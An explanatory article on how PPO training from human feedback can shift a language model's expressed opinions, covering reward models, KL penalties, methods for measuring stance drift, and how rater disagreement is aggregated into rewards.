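# How PPO training from human feedback can shift a language model's opinions

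## How PPO training from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that responses the reward model scores highly become more probable. The systems that made RLHF famous, including OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this step.

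Most of the judgements concern helpfulness, accuracy and tone. But a response to a question about immigration or abortion also expresses a position or avoids one, and the score covers the whole response. If responses on one side of a topic tend to score higher, PPO makes that side more common in the model's output, whether or not anyone intended it.

### From pretraining to the reward model

A developer first trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The result is the base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush and then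 continues with fragments about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. A base model given "Should immigration be reduced?" may continue it as an opinion column, a forum thread or an exam paper, and the opinions it expresses depend on which of these it writes.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a pretrained language model into an assistant by training it to imitate example responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the method behind InstructGPT, which later work used as a template. Its SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations from a team of about 40 contractors. The resulting model answers questions, and it has already learned a way of handling contested ones from the contractors' examples.

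The next step is to collect preference pairs, each made up of a chosen and a rejected response. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, which yields six to 36 pairs per prompt. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They also ticked boxes for whether a response expressed an opinion or a moral judgement, but the boxes did not record which opinion, and such responses were too rare to reveal any difference between models.

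The reward model is a language model whose last layer now outputs a single number, the score r. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a person picks one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

loss = −ln σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

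Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance of the human choice is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the predicted chance would fall to 27% and the loss would rise to 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs.

Adding 5 to every score leaves the reward model's loss unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, concludes that comparisons can only reveal differences in reward. A score of 1.2 for a response against immigration cuts is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt, such as one in favour of the cuts. The survey also shows that, when the reward is a weighted sum of text features,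 fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the differences in those features between chosen and rejected responses. Any feature that separates the two can receive a weight, including length, politeness and, if the chosen responses lean one way, the side a response takes. Such a lean can arise without any political choice by the annotators if the better-written responses in the data happened to share a position.

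The preferences used in training come from a narrower group than the phrase "human feedback" suggests. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and did not claim to capture human values in general.

### One prompt through one update

With the reward model fixed, PPO starts work on a copy of the SFT model. This copy is the policy: the language model in training, regarded as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The aim is to maximize, on average over prompts x and sampled responses y,

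r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is a second, frozen copy, normally of the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and the coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes that distance. Annotators take no part in this stage. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 unlabeled prompts for PPO, and the reward model did all the scoring.

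*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) explains that a PPO update needs four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model. The value model estimates, before a response is complete, how much reward the response will bring. The example below uses invented scores and probabilities, but its β of 0.05 and clipping range of 0.2 are the main settings Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used to train an open 13-billion-parameter model in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

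Suppose the prompt is "Should immigration be reduced?" and the policy samples a response that begins with "No" and argues that immigrants fill vacancies and pay taxes. "No" has a probability of 0.30 as the first token under the current policy. The reward model scores the finished response at 1.2.

PPO then subtracts the KL penalty from the score. Suppose the response is about 7.4 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 2, so the penalty is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 and the net reward is 1.1. In practice, PPO applies the penalty token by token and adds the score at the last token, but without discounting the sum is the same. The two models are identical at the start of a run, when the penalty is zero, so this example comes from partway through. A response that has become less probable than under the reference model receives a small bonus.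 *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the KL divergence as the average of these log-ratios over the policy's own responses. This average cannot be negative.

PPO compares the reward of 1.1 with the value model's estimate of what the policy usually gets on this prompt. The difference is called the advantage. If the estimate before the first token was 0.7, the advantage is 0.4, and because it is positive, PPO will raise the probability of the tokens in the response. If the policy had instead sampled a response in favour of cuts, with a score of 0.6 and the same penalty, the advantage would have been −0.2 and PPO would have lowered the probability of its tokens. Working implementations smooth the calculation with generalized advantage estimation, which mixes measured rewards with the value model's later predictions, but the logic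 is the same.

A single comparison of this kind cannot show whether a response scored well because of its position or its quality. The "No" response may have scored well because it was clear, and the next clear response may argue the opposite. Over thousands of updates, these chance differences in quality tend to cancel out, leaving any systematic difference in score between the sides.

Last comes the step itself. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games, and language-model training took over their clipped objective. Write ρ for a token's new probability divided by its probability under the policy that sampled the response, and A for the advantage. For each token PPO maximizes

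min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and A = 0.4, the objective for "No" grows as its probability climbs from 0.30 to 0.36, a ratio of 1.2, and is flat from there on. For a token with a negative advantage the flat part starts once the ratio has dropped to 0.8. The minimum makes the rule lopsided on purpose: it ignores further movement in the profitable direction, but if a token with a positive advantage has *lost* probability, the full gradient still pushes it back up.

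### Clipping and the KL penalty do different jobs

PPO for language models thus restrains the policy in two ways, which people easily confuse. Clipping restrains how far each update moves from the previous policy, while the KL penalty restrains drift from the reference model over the whole run.

Clipping also limits the ratio only loosely. According to Schulman and colleagues, it removes the incentive to push the ratio outside its range. The ratio can still leave that range after a large gradient step, or after updates for other prompts, since all prompts share the same parameters. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation, one that takes little compute, to a trust region, which is an explicit limit on how far the policy may move in one update. Clipping also has no effect until the policy has moved. Ziegler and colleagues made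 four passes over each batch of responses, so clipping could take effect from the second pass. Ivison and colleagues settled on one pass because more passes destabilized training. With a single gradient step per batch, the ratio to the previous policy is still exactly 1 when PPO computes the gradient, so only the learning rate limits the size of the step.

Clipping restarts with each batch, so small changes can add up to a large shift in a model's opinions. If a response starts with a probability of 1% and grows by the permitted 20% at each of 20 successive updates, its probability reaches 38%. Ivison and colleagues needed about 900 gradient steps for training to converge.

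The KL penalty, by contrast, always measures from the same place. The simplest case has two outcomes. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, while the policy now answers "no" 80% of the time. The divergence of the policy from the reference model is

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats

A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. Their order matters because the first distribution supplies the weights. Swapping them, to measure the divergence of the reference model from the policy, gives 0.223 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty for the policy's move from 50% to 80% is about 0.01 units of reward, which is small compared with the score differences in the example above. Real responses have far more than two possible outcomes, and the divergence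 includes every change in wording, length and layout as well as any change of position.

Ziegler and colleagues justified the penalty by saying that it preserves variety in the output, keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid, and kept the writing coherent and on topic in their style tasks. They did not list preventing shifts in the model's opinions as a reason. Zheng and colleagues compared many ways of constraining the policy and found that only a penalty on KL divergence or on entropy (the spread of the distribution) kept training stable for long.

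The literature uses "KL penalty" for two different things, which are easy to confuse. Schulman and colleagues tested a penalty on distance from the previous policy as an alternative to clipping. The penalty in RLHF is a separate addition that measures distance from a different baseline.

### Away from which model?

When people say that training has moved a model "away from its base behaviour", they may mean away from the base model or from the SFT model. PPO normally measures only how far the model has moved from the SFT model.

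Suppose the base model, prompted to answer yes or no, opposes immigration cuts in 50% of its answers, and supervised fine-tuning raises this to 70%. PPO starts from the fine-tuned model and penalizes KL divergence from it. The divergence is zero if the policy stays at 70% and rises to 0.087 nats if it drifts back to the base model's 50%. The penalty therefore keeps the policy near the fine-tuned model's behavior, including any shift in opinion that occurred during fine-tuning, and a low KL value in a training log doesn't show how far the policy is from the base model.

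There are exceptions. Ziegler and colleagues, working before supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations became the standard first step, measured distance from the pretrained model. For their style tasks, that model had received some further training on books. Ouyang and colleagues measured distance from the SFT model, but in a variant named PPO-ptx they added a second term that raises the probability of ordinary pretraining text, to recover performance lost on standard language benchmarks. This term pulls the policy back toward the kind of text the base model learned from, but it does not measure the policy's distance from the base model.

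In longer pipelines, the reference model changes again. Lambert describes it as the model from the previous training stage, and by 2026 that stage may itself have followed several rounds of preference training.

### Where PPO stands in 2026

PPO was the default in 2022 but no longer is. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which spread widely from late 2023, uses the exact solution of the same KL-regularized objective to train directly on preference pairs. It needs no separate reward model or sampling from the policy during training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the reinforcement learning but drops the value model. It samples several responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage from its score relative to the rest of the group.

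The kind of reward has also changed. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Lambert places much of the current innovation there and treats RLHF as one component of post-training, which covers everything after pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3, which is fully documented, went through supervised training on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs, and then verifiable-reward training on roughly 10,000 prompts. Verifiable-reward training can also penalize distance from a reference model, but Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that the best practices differ.

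No program can check the answer to "Should immigration be reduced?", so developers who train on such questions directly still need preferences, written principles or examples. PPO is one way to apply the preferences. Liu and colleagues call it an important baseline in open-source pipelines, but note that it requires repeated sampling and an extra value model, and depends heavily on the quality of the reward model. Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on five datasets and found that PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher across benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. None of those benchmarks measured positions on contested topics, so the comparison doesn't show which algorithm shifts opinions more. Because the leading companies don't publish full training details, outsiders also can't assume that PPO produced a given opinion in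 a current commercial model.

### Expressed opinions and beliefs

The policy's expressed opinion on a question is its stance distribution, meaning how often its responses support, oppose or stay neutral. For the immigration question, we can estimate this by asking the policy that question a thousand times and counting the responses that take each stance. If the share of responses that oppose rises from 40% before PPO to 60% after it, the expressed opinion has changed.

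It is much harder to establish whether anything like a belief has changed. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to measure honesty, which would require comparing a model's output with what it "believes" (their quotation marks). They saw no way to infer beliefs from a black box, so they instead measured whether the model's statements were true.

Another reason for caution is that the reward model scores text and PPO changes the probability of text, so quite different internal changes could produce the same shift in the shares of answers. The network might come to represent immigration differently, or it might keep its old representation and learn to argue a particular side when answering as an assistant. It might also just write fewer neutral answers, in which case the shares of "support" and "oppose" can both grow while the balance between them stays the same.

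Some evidence suggests that preference training can change much of what a model writes without much effect on what it can recall. In the PPO runs of Ivison and colleagues, scores on a broad test of factual knowledge stayed between 54.9 and 56.0, compared with 55.4 for the SFT model. Training on one dataset raised the truthfulness score from 56.6 to 71.5, and training on another lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 79.4. These results are only an analogy for changes in opinion, because recalling facts is different from holding a view on a subject such as immigration.

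A slanted answer may come from a habit tied to one way of asking or from a change in how the network represents the topic. The difference may hardly matter to someone reading the responses, but it matters a good deal for predicting the model's next answer. A habit may disappear when the question takes another form, whereas a changed representation would probably affect answers across many forms. A single questionnaire cannot show whether the slant comes from a habit or a changed representation.

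## Measuring a model's opinions before and after training

To find out whether PPO changed a model's opinions, researchers ask two checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) the same questions and compare the stance distributions. PPO normally starts from the SFT model, so that is the right "before" checkpoint. Training also changes how the model answers questions of every kind, so a learned tendency to write longer answers or commit to a position less often can look like a change in opinion.

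### The V-PRISM procedure

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions through fine-tuning and preference training with a test set called V-PRISM. They built it from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts on value-related subjects written by people in 75 countries. Many of the prompts were statements, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rephrase them as questions. They then used software to group the questions by meaning into 22 clusters and picked 11 on which people's values clearly differ, including immigration, abortion, climate change and the death penalty. After using GPT-4o to filter out questions that did not depend on values, they drew 50 at random from each topic, 550 in all.

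At each checkpoint the model writes five responses to every question. The sampling temperature, which controls how much the choice of tokens varies, is 0.7. Output stops at 256 tokens, although PPO training allowed the same models up to 1,024. A response that argues for immigration before arguing against it may therefore lose its second half and look supportive.

GPT-4o then receives the question, the response and the topic name, and classifies the response as support, neutral or oppose. Bhatia and colleagues use its probabilities for all three options, so an ambiguous response can count as 0.6 support and 0.4 neutral. They checked 100 responses by hand and found the classifications consistent with human judgment.

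The stance refers to the topic, however the question is worded. A "no" to "Should immigration be reduced?" counts as support for immigration, so stances can be averaged over questions phrased in opposite directions. This works less well when the topic label names a field of debate. A response can oppose the death penalty, but it's hard to say what it would mean to oppose "elections and politics" or "family and relationship values", which are both labels in V-PRISM.

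### The three measures on a small example

Write p(s | x, y, T) for the probability that response y to question x takes stance s on topic T. The three measures are then:

stance distribution: v_s(T) = average of p(s | x, y, T) over the questions on T and the sampled responses

drift magnitude: M_s = v_s(T) at the later checkpoint − v_s(T) at the earlier checkpoint

drift time = (steps until v_s(T) comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value) / (total steps)

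Suppose a test has only two questions on immigration and takes two responses to each. The classifier gives these invented probabilities for the SFT model:

| Response | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, first response | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Question 1, second response | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Question 2, first response | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Question 2, second response | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
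| **Stance distribution** | **0.35** | **0.55** | **0.10** |

After 1,000 steps of PPO, the distribution is 0.55 support, 0.35 neutral and 0.10 oppose. The drift magnitudes are +0.20, −0.20 and 0. They always add up to zero because each distribution adds up to one.

We need the intermediate checkpoints to calculate the drift time. Suppose support, measured every 200 steps from step 0 to step 1,000, is 0.35, 0.46, 0.54, 0.57, 0.56 and 0.55. It peaks at 0.57 at step 600. If the confidence interval for that peak is 0.53 to 0.61, support first enters the interval at step 400, so the drift time is 400 / 1,000 = 0.4.

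A noisier test would have given a lower drift time for the same run. If the interval ran from 0.45 to 0.69, support would already be inside it at step 200, giving a drift time of 0.2. If support had never moved, it would be inside the interval at the first checkpoint. A low drift time therefore indicates an early shift in opinions only when the drift magnitude is clearly larger than the noise.

V-PRISM collects 250 responses per topic, five to each of 50 questions. If all the responses were independent, the 95% margin of error around a share of 50% would be about 6 percentage points. But responses to the same question tend to be similar. If all five always expressed the same opinion, the test would in effect have 50 responses, and the margin would be about 14 points. Calculating the change on each question first, and then the margin of error for the average of the 50 changes, is better because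 it removes the differences between easy and divisive questions.

### Why base models make a poor baseline

To measure the effect of post-training as a whole, researchers have to start from the base model, which is much harder. V-PRISM's neutral option also covers responses that avoid a stance, so if a base model continues a question instead of answering it, the text will probably count as neutral. Bhatia and colleagues append "Response:" to the question to encourage base models to answer. Even so, part of any fall in neutrality during fine-tuning may only reflect the model learning to answer questions.

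Multiple-choice surveys work less well on base models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models and recorded the probability of each answer letter. All the models leaned toward the letter A, especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer. When the researchers averaged over different option orders, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question. Americans' answers split almost evenly on the question about sex, while most people say they did not give birth in the past year, but the base models' answers did not show this contrast.

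A 50–50 split from a base model on such a survey is therefore poor evidence that the model holds a moderate view. The census questions are about demographics, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern with the opinion surveys that earlier studies had used.

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, report that Labat and colleagues gave up on surveying base models because the answers varied too much with the phrasing. Lerner and Yvon instead use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of L tokens with probability P, perplexity is 2 to the power of −(1/L) × log₂ P, so a perplexity of 8 corresponds to a choice among eight equally likely tokens. This method needs no questions and works on both base and fine-tuned models. Across ten models and 37 languages, they found that the models predicted texts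 from social-democratic parties better than texts from far-right and nationalist ones. On speeches from the European Parliament, the perplexities of base models and their instruction-tuned versions correlated at 0.99, and Lerner and Yvon conclude that instruction tuning hardly affects fairness measured this way.

That conclusion doesn't apply to stances. A model can predict a party's speeches well without favoring the party in its answers to users. PPO could shift most of a model's answers on immigration from neutral to supportive while leaving the parties' perplexity ranking almost unchanged.

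### Wording and the order of options

Models that do answer questions remain sensitive to wording. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* with the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They gave the statements to GPT-3.5 and to Mistral 7B, a small open model, in ten wordings that differed by a word or two, such as "opinion" for "view". GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements depending on the wording, and Mistral 7B on 14. Asking GPT-3.5 for its opinion of the statements instead of how it "perceives" them moved it from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social one. This shift was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on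 the test website's 2020 chart.

The order of the options also affects the answers. When *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the order for variants of Phi-3-mini, a small model, the average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. These models favored options later in the list, whereas the models in the census study favored the letter A, so no single correction will suit every model. To compensate for the order effect, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reversed the options for half of the samples and converted the answers back to the original scale.

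A bias in how a model answers questions cancels out of a before-and-after comparison only if it affects both checkpoints equally. Preference training changes how a model responds to instructions, and may well change its reaction to a particular word or option letter too, so the comparison needs several wordings at both checkpoints.

Repeating an identical prompt can show whether a model's scores are consistent, but not which opinions they measure. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three political questionnaires to 26 models, ten times each. The scores were repeatable, with differences between models accounting for roughly 90% or more of the variance. But scores on the Political Compass's social axis had almost no correlation (0.05) with another questionnaire's scale for attitudes to authority, and a substantial one (−0.64) with its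 scale for cultural progressivism. If a model's score on that axis shifts after PPO, researchers could easily misidentify which of its opinions changed.

### The dispute over forced-choice tests

The Political Compass offers four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral one. Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that had given it to language models, 10 of which used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. When the researchers left out such prompting, the open model Zephyr and three of the four GPT models they tested never gave a valid answer. The highest rate of valid answers for any model was about three-quarters. In 100 invalid answers that the researchers read, the model emphasized that it could not express an opinion in 95, argued both sides in 63, and refused outright in only 6.

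Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only when forced to, the side it takes is weak evidence about the model. Models also responded differently depending on how the prompt forced a choice. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction to choose, but stopped giving valid answers when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. One version of GPT-3.5 complied more often as the prompts became more forceful.

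Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to write about the same statements in formats such as blog posts and opinion pieces. The prompts still demanded a clear stance, so the main difference was that the models wrote prose instead of choosing from listed options. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in prose, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement. The prose answers were generally more right-leaning and more libertarian, but this may be because the prose format encourages disagreement in general. Such a format would shift the score in whichever direction the test assigns to disagreement with those statements.

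Free text was not stable either. Across ten open-ended prompts, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 13 statements and Mistral on ten.

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, goes further and suggests that the left lean many studies report may be a product of the forced-choice format. Tam gave 84 sentence openings, such as "Medicare for All would", to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base version often continued them as advocacy, for the left on some prompts and the right on others. The tuned version gave a balanced overview on every political prompt. A forced-choice test doesn't allow a balanced overview, and according to Tam it cannot distinguish a liberal bias from default choices that happen to match liberal ones.

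This is a good reason not to infer a lean from forced choices alone, but it is weaker as evidence that no lean exists. Tam studied one small model from 2024, and a model that gives a balanced overview might still favor one side if the user asked for a recommendation. Many users do press for one, and the model's answer then matters to them, even if an artificial questionnaire first revealed the lean.

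Defenders of forced-choice tests mostly argue that they are practical. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that the Political Compass misses the richness of open-ended answers but describes it as a consistent and manageable way to compare many models. It also cites earlier work in which models leaned the same way on several different questionnaires. The study limits its conclusions to positions on that test, which seems right. For a before-and-after comparison, free text under realistic prompts should be the main measure. A forced-choice test can supplement it by showing which side the model picks when pressed to choose, provided the researcher also reports how often each checkpoint complied.

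### Free-text tests of commercial chatbots

Companies and newspapers have also moved to free text, but they don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from a charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking model scored the responses from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

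OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than their predecessors. The highest score among those earlier models was o3's, at 0.138. Strongly charged liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly charged conservative ones. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses in real use showed signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT use has nothing to do with politics.

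The score measures the severity of bias, not its direction. A model that moved from a mild left slant to an equally mild right slant could keep the same score, so the evaluation can't replace a stance distribution. GPT-5 thinking also graded itself along with the other models.

The Washington Post used a simpler scheme in its 2026 article "Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them", sorting answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's "Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions", Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 57%. xAI's Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. Even Arya, which the platform Gab says it built on conservative principles,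 gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

Critics objected that the Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. They also objected that some questions assigned the right a position most conservatives reject, such as conquering territory for its resources. One critic repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Post had found that 80% of that model's answers gave only left-leaning arguments, and the critic got a similar share with the same instructions. The share fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the Post's instructions.

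The criticism shows that the 80% figure doesn't describe ordinary use, but it doesn't show that the model is neutral. When the same critic dropped the fringe questions and scored which side each answer favored, about 73% of GPT-5.5's answers still leaned left to some degree, although most of them gave right-leaning arguments real consideration. An answer can mention both sides and still favor one, so researchers have to specify which of these a test measures.

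### Separating engagement from stance

A model can also change how often it takes a position. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) shows how an average score can hide this. On a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), three systems could all average 5: one that refuses every question and gets the midpoint by default, one that gives everyone a balanced answer, and one that gives liberal answers to liberals and conservative answers to conservatives.

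Timoneda's audit recorded whether a system answered separately from what stance it took. The audit covered 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems on five topics. In most of them, the user revealed a randomly assigned political identity before asking the question. Answers that endorsed a middle position counted as stances, while those that laid out both sides without endorsing either counted as refusals. V-PRISM would classify both kinds of answer as neutral.

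On abortion, GPT-5.5 refused only 7% of the time, and its average stance ranged from 8.40 with strongly liberal users to 4.82 with strongly conservative ones. The other five systems refused between 76% and 100% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of those to everyone else. Grok 4.3 took a position in only 15% of its answers, and these were mostly restrictive, which seems inconsistent with the left-leaning majority in the Post's test. The two tests differ in topics, prompts and scoring, so neither result refutes the other.

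We can separate the two effects in the invented example above in the same way. Support for immigration rose from 0.35 to 0.55, while the share of answers that took either side rose from 0.45 to 0.65. Among answers that took a side, the share in support rose from 78% to 85%. If it had stayed at 78%, overall support would still have reached 0.51. So about 0.16 of the 0.20 increase came from the model taking a side more often, and only 0.04 from a change in which side it took.

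Estimates of a model's opinions are unreliable when it refuses most questions. Claude's answers on abortion moved 0.30 points toward the user's side for each step on Timoneda's five-step scale of user identity. The true figure could be anywhere from −2.55 to 2.59, depending on how Claude would have answered the questions it refused. Training that makes a model refuse more often creates the same uncertainty when its opinions are measured again.

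Averages over a topic can also hide shifts in opposite directions. If PPO raises support by 0.3 on half of the questions and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, the drift magnitude for the topic is zero. The shifts would still be visible in the changes on individual questions.

All of these tests depend on a classifier, and classifiers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Timoneda's two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gave stance scores that correlated at 0.92, but their scores correlated at 0.74 with a human coder's annotations of 700 classifications. Röttger and colleagues' classifier matched human labels in at least 99% of cases, but its task was easier because the prompts had told the models to take a clear stance.

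### The least a comparison must report

Röttger and colleagues recommend making claims only about the settings tested. For a claim that PPO moved a model's opinions, readers need at least the following to see what those settings were and whether the change is real:

- both checkpoints, identified by training stage and step, with the model from which PPO started as the "before"
- the complete prompts, temperature, output limit and number of samples, which must be the same at both checkpoints
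- for each topic, the shares of support, opposition, endorsed middle positions and non-answers
- results for several wordings, and for different option orders if the test is multiple choice
- the classifier's exact version and instructions, and its agreement with human coders on responses from each checkpoint, since training may have made the responses harder to classify
- the change on each question, with a confidence interval over questions
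- the change that appears when the same checkpoint takes the test twice, which shows how much "drift" sampling alone produces
- the responses themselves, so that others can classify them again

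## Checking the preference data and reward model for opinions

Comparing a model's opinions before and after PPO can reveal a shift only after it has happened. The preference data and reward model can be checked before the run begins, and this takes little effort. The check is whether responses on one side of a topic systematically score higher than equally good responses on the other. How far PPO would then move the policy also depends on β and on how often the SFT model already takes each side.

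### Who the raters are

The most obvious source of a lean in the reward model is raters who share it. Ouyang and colleagues hired InstructGPT's contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers selected people who were good at spotting sensitive content and whose judgments tended to match their own, which may have narrowed the range of opinion. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a university degree, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. The survey had no questions about politics, so it doesn't show which way the contractors' views on, say, American immigration policy would have pushed the reward model.

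Raters' politics can affect some judgments but not others. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Conservatives rated the responses about 27% more emotionally aware and 28% more sensitive than liberals did. Politics had no significant effect on ratings of helpfulness, toxicity or stereotyping. The helpfulness result is mildly reassuring because much preference data comes from asking raters which response is more helpful. But I expect political differences to be largest when responses argue opposite sides of a policy, and these did not.

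The difference in ratings affected the models trained on them. When Ali's team used DPO to train separate models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, the models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness.

### What happens when raters disagree

A reward model receives a prompt and a response, but no information about who is judging them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's politics. When raters disagree, the reward model still has to combine their judgments into a single score for each response.

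Suppose that raters compare three responses to "Should immigration be reduced?" One argues against cuts, one argues for them, and one sets out both sides. The raters fall into three invented groups:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Against cuts | Balanced | For cuts |
| 35% | For cuts | Balanced | Against cuts |
| 25% | Balanced | Against cuts | For cuts |

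The balanced response beats the one against cuts in 60% of comparisons and the one for cuts in 65%, an average of 62.5%. The response against cuts wins 40% of its comparisons with the balanced response and 65% with the one for cuts, an average of 52.5%. The response for cuts wins 35% of its comparisons with each of the others. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these figures, with the lowest score set to zero, gives the balanced response a score of 0.76, the one against cuts 0.48 and the one for cuts 0.

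The scores follow the average win rates, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they always do, given unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to score each response freely. Ranking candidates by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the lowest possible loss, each response's average predicted win rate must equal its actual one:

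average over z of σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = average over z of P(y beats z)

For the balanced response, the predicted rates are σ(0.28) = 57% and σ(0.76) = 68%, which average 62.5%, as they should. The left side of the equation increases as r(y) increases, so a response with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score.

In this example, the balanced response scores highest even though three-quarters of the raters most wanted a response that took a side. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favor compromises that no group strongly objects to. Pooling can therefore reward hedging even if few raters like it best. Of the two responses that take a side, the one against cuts has an advantage of 0.48. The 35% of raters who put the other response first reduced that advantage, but the reward model cannot give them the response they want.

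The result also depends on which responses the developer includes. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five voters rank blue above red and red above green, while the other two rank red first, green second and blue last. Red wins seven pairwise votes and blue six, so red comes first under the Borda count, although a majority likes blue best. Without green, blue wins three votes to two. Near-copies of a response can have similar effects, according to Halpern and colleagues, and language models readily produce them. The mix of opinions in the sampled responses can therefore affect the scores even if the raters stay the same.

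The Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If the information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit and the other 20% better off by 10, the average gain is 1.2 units. But responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores them lower.

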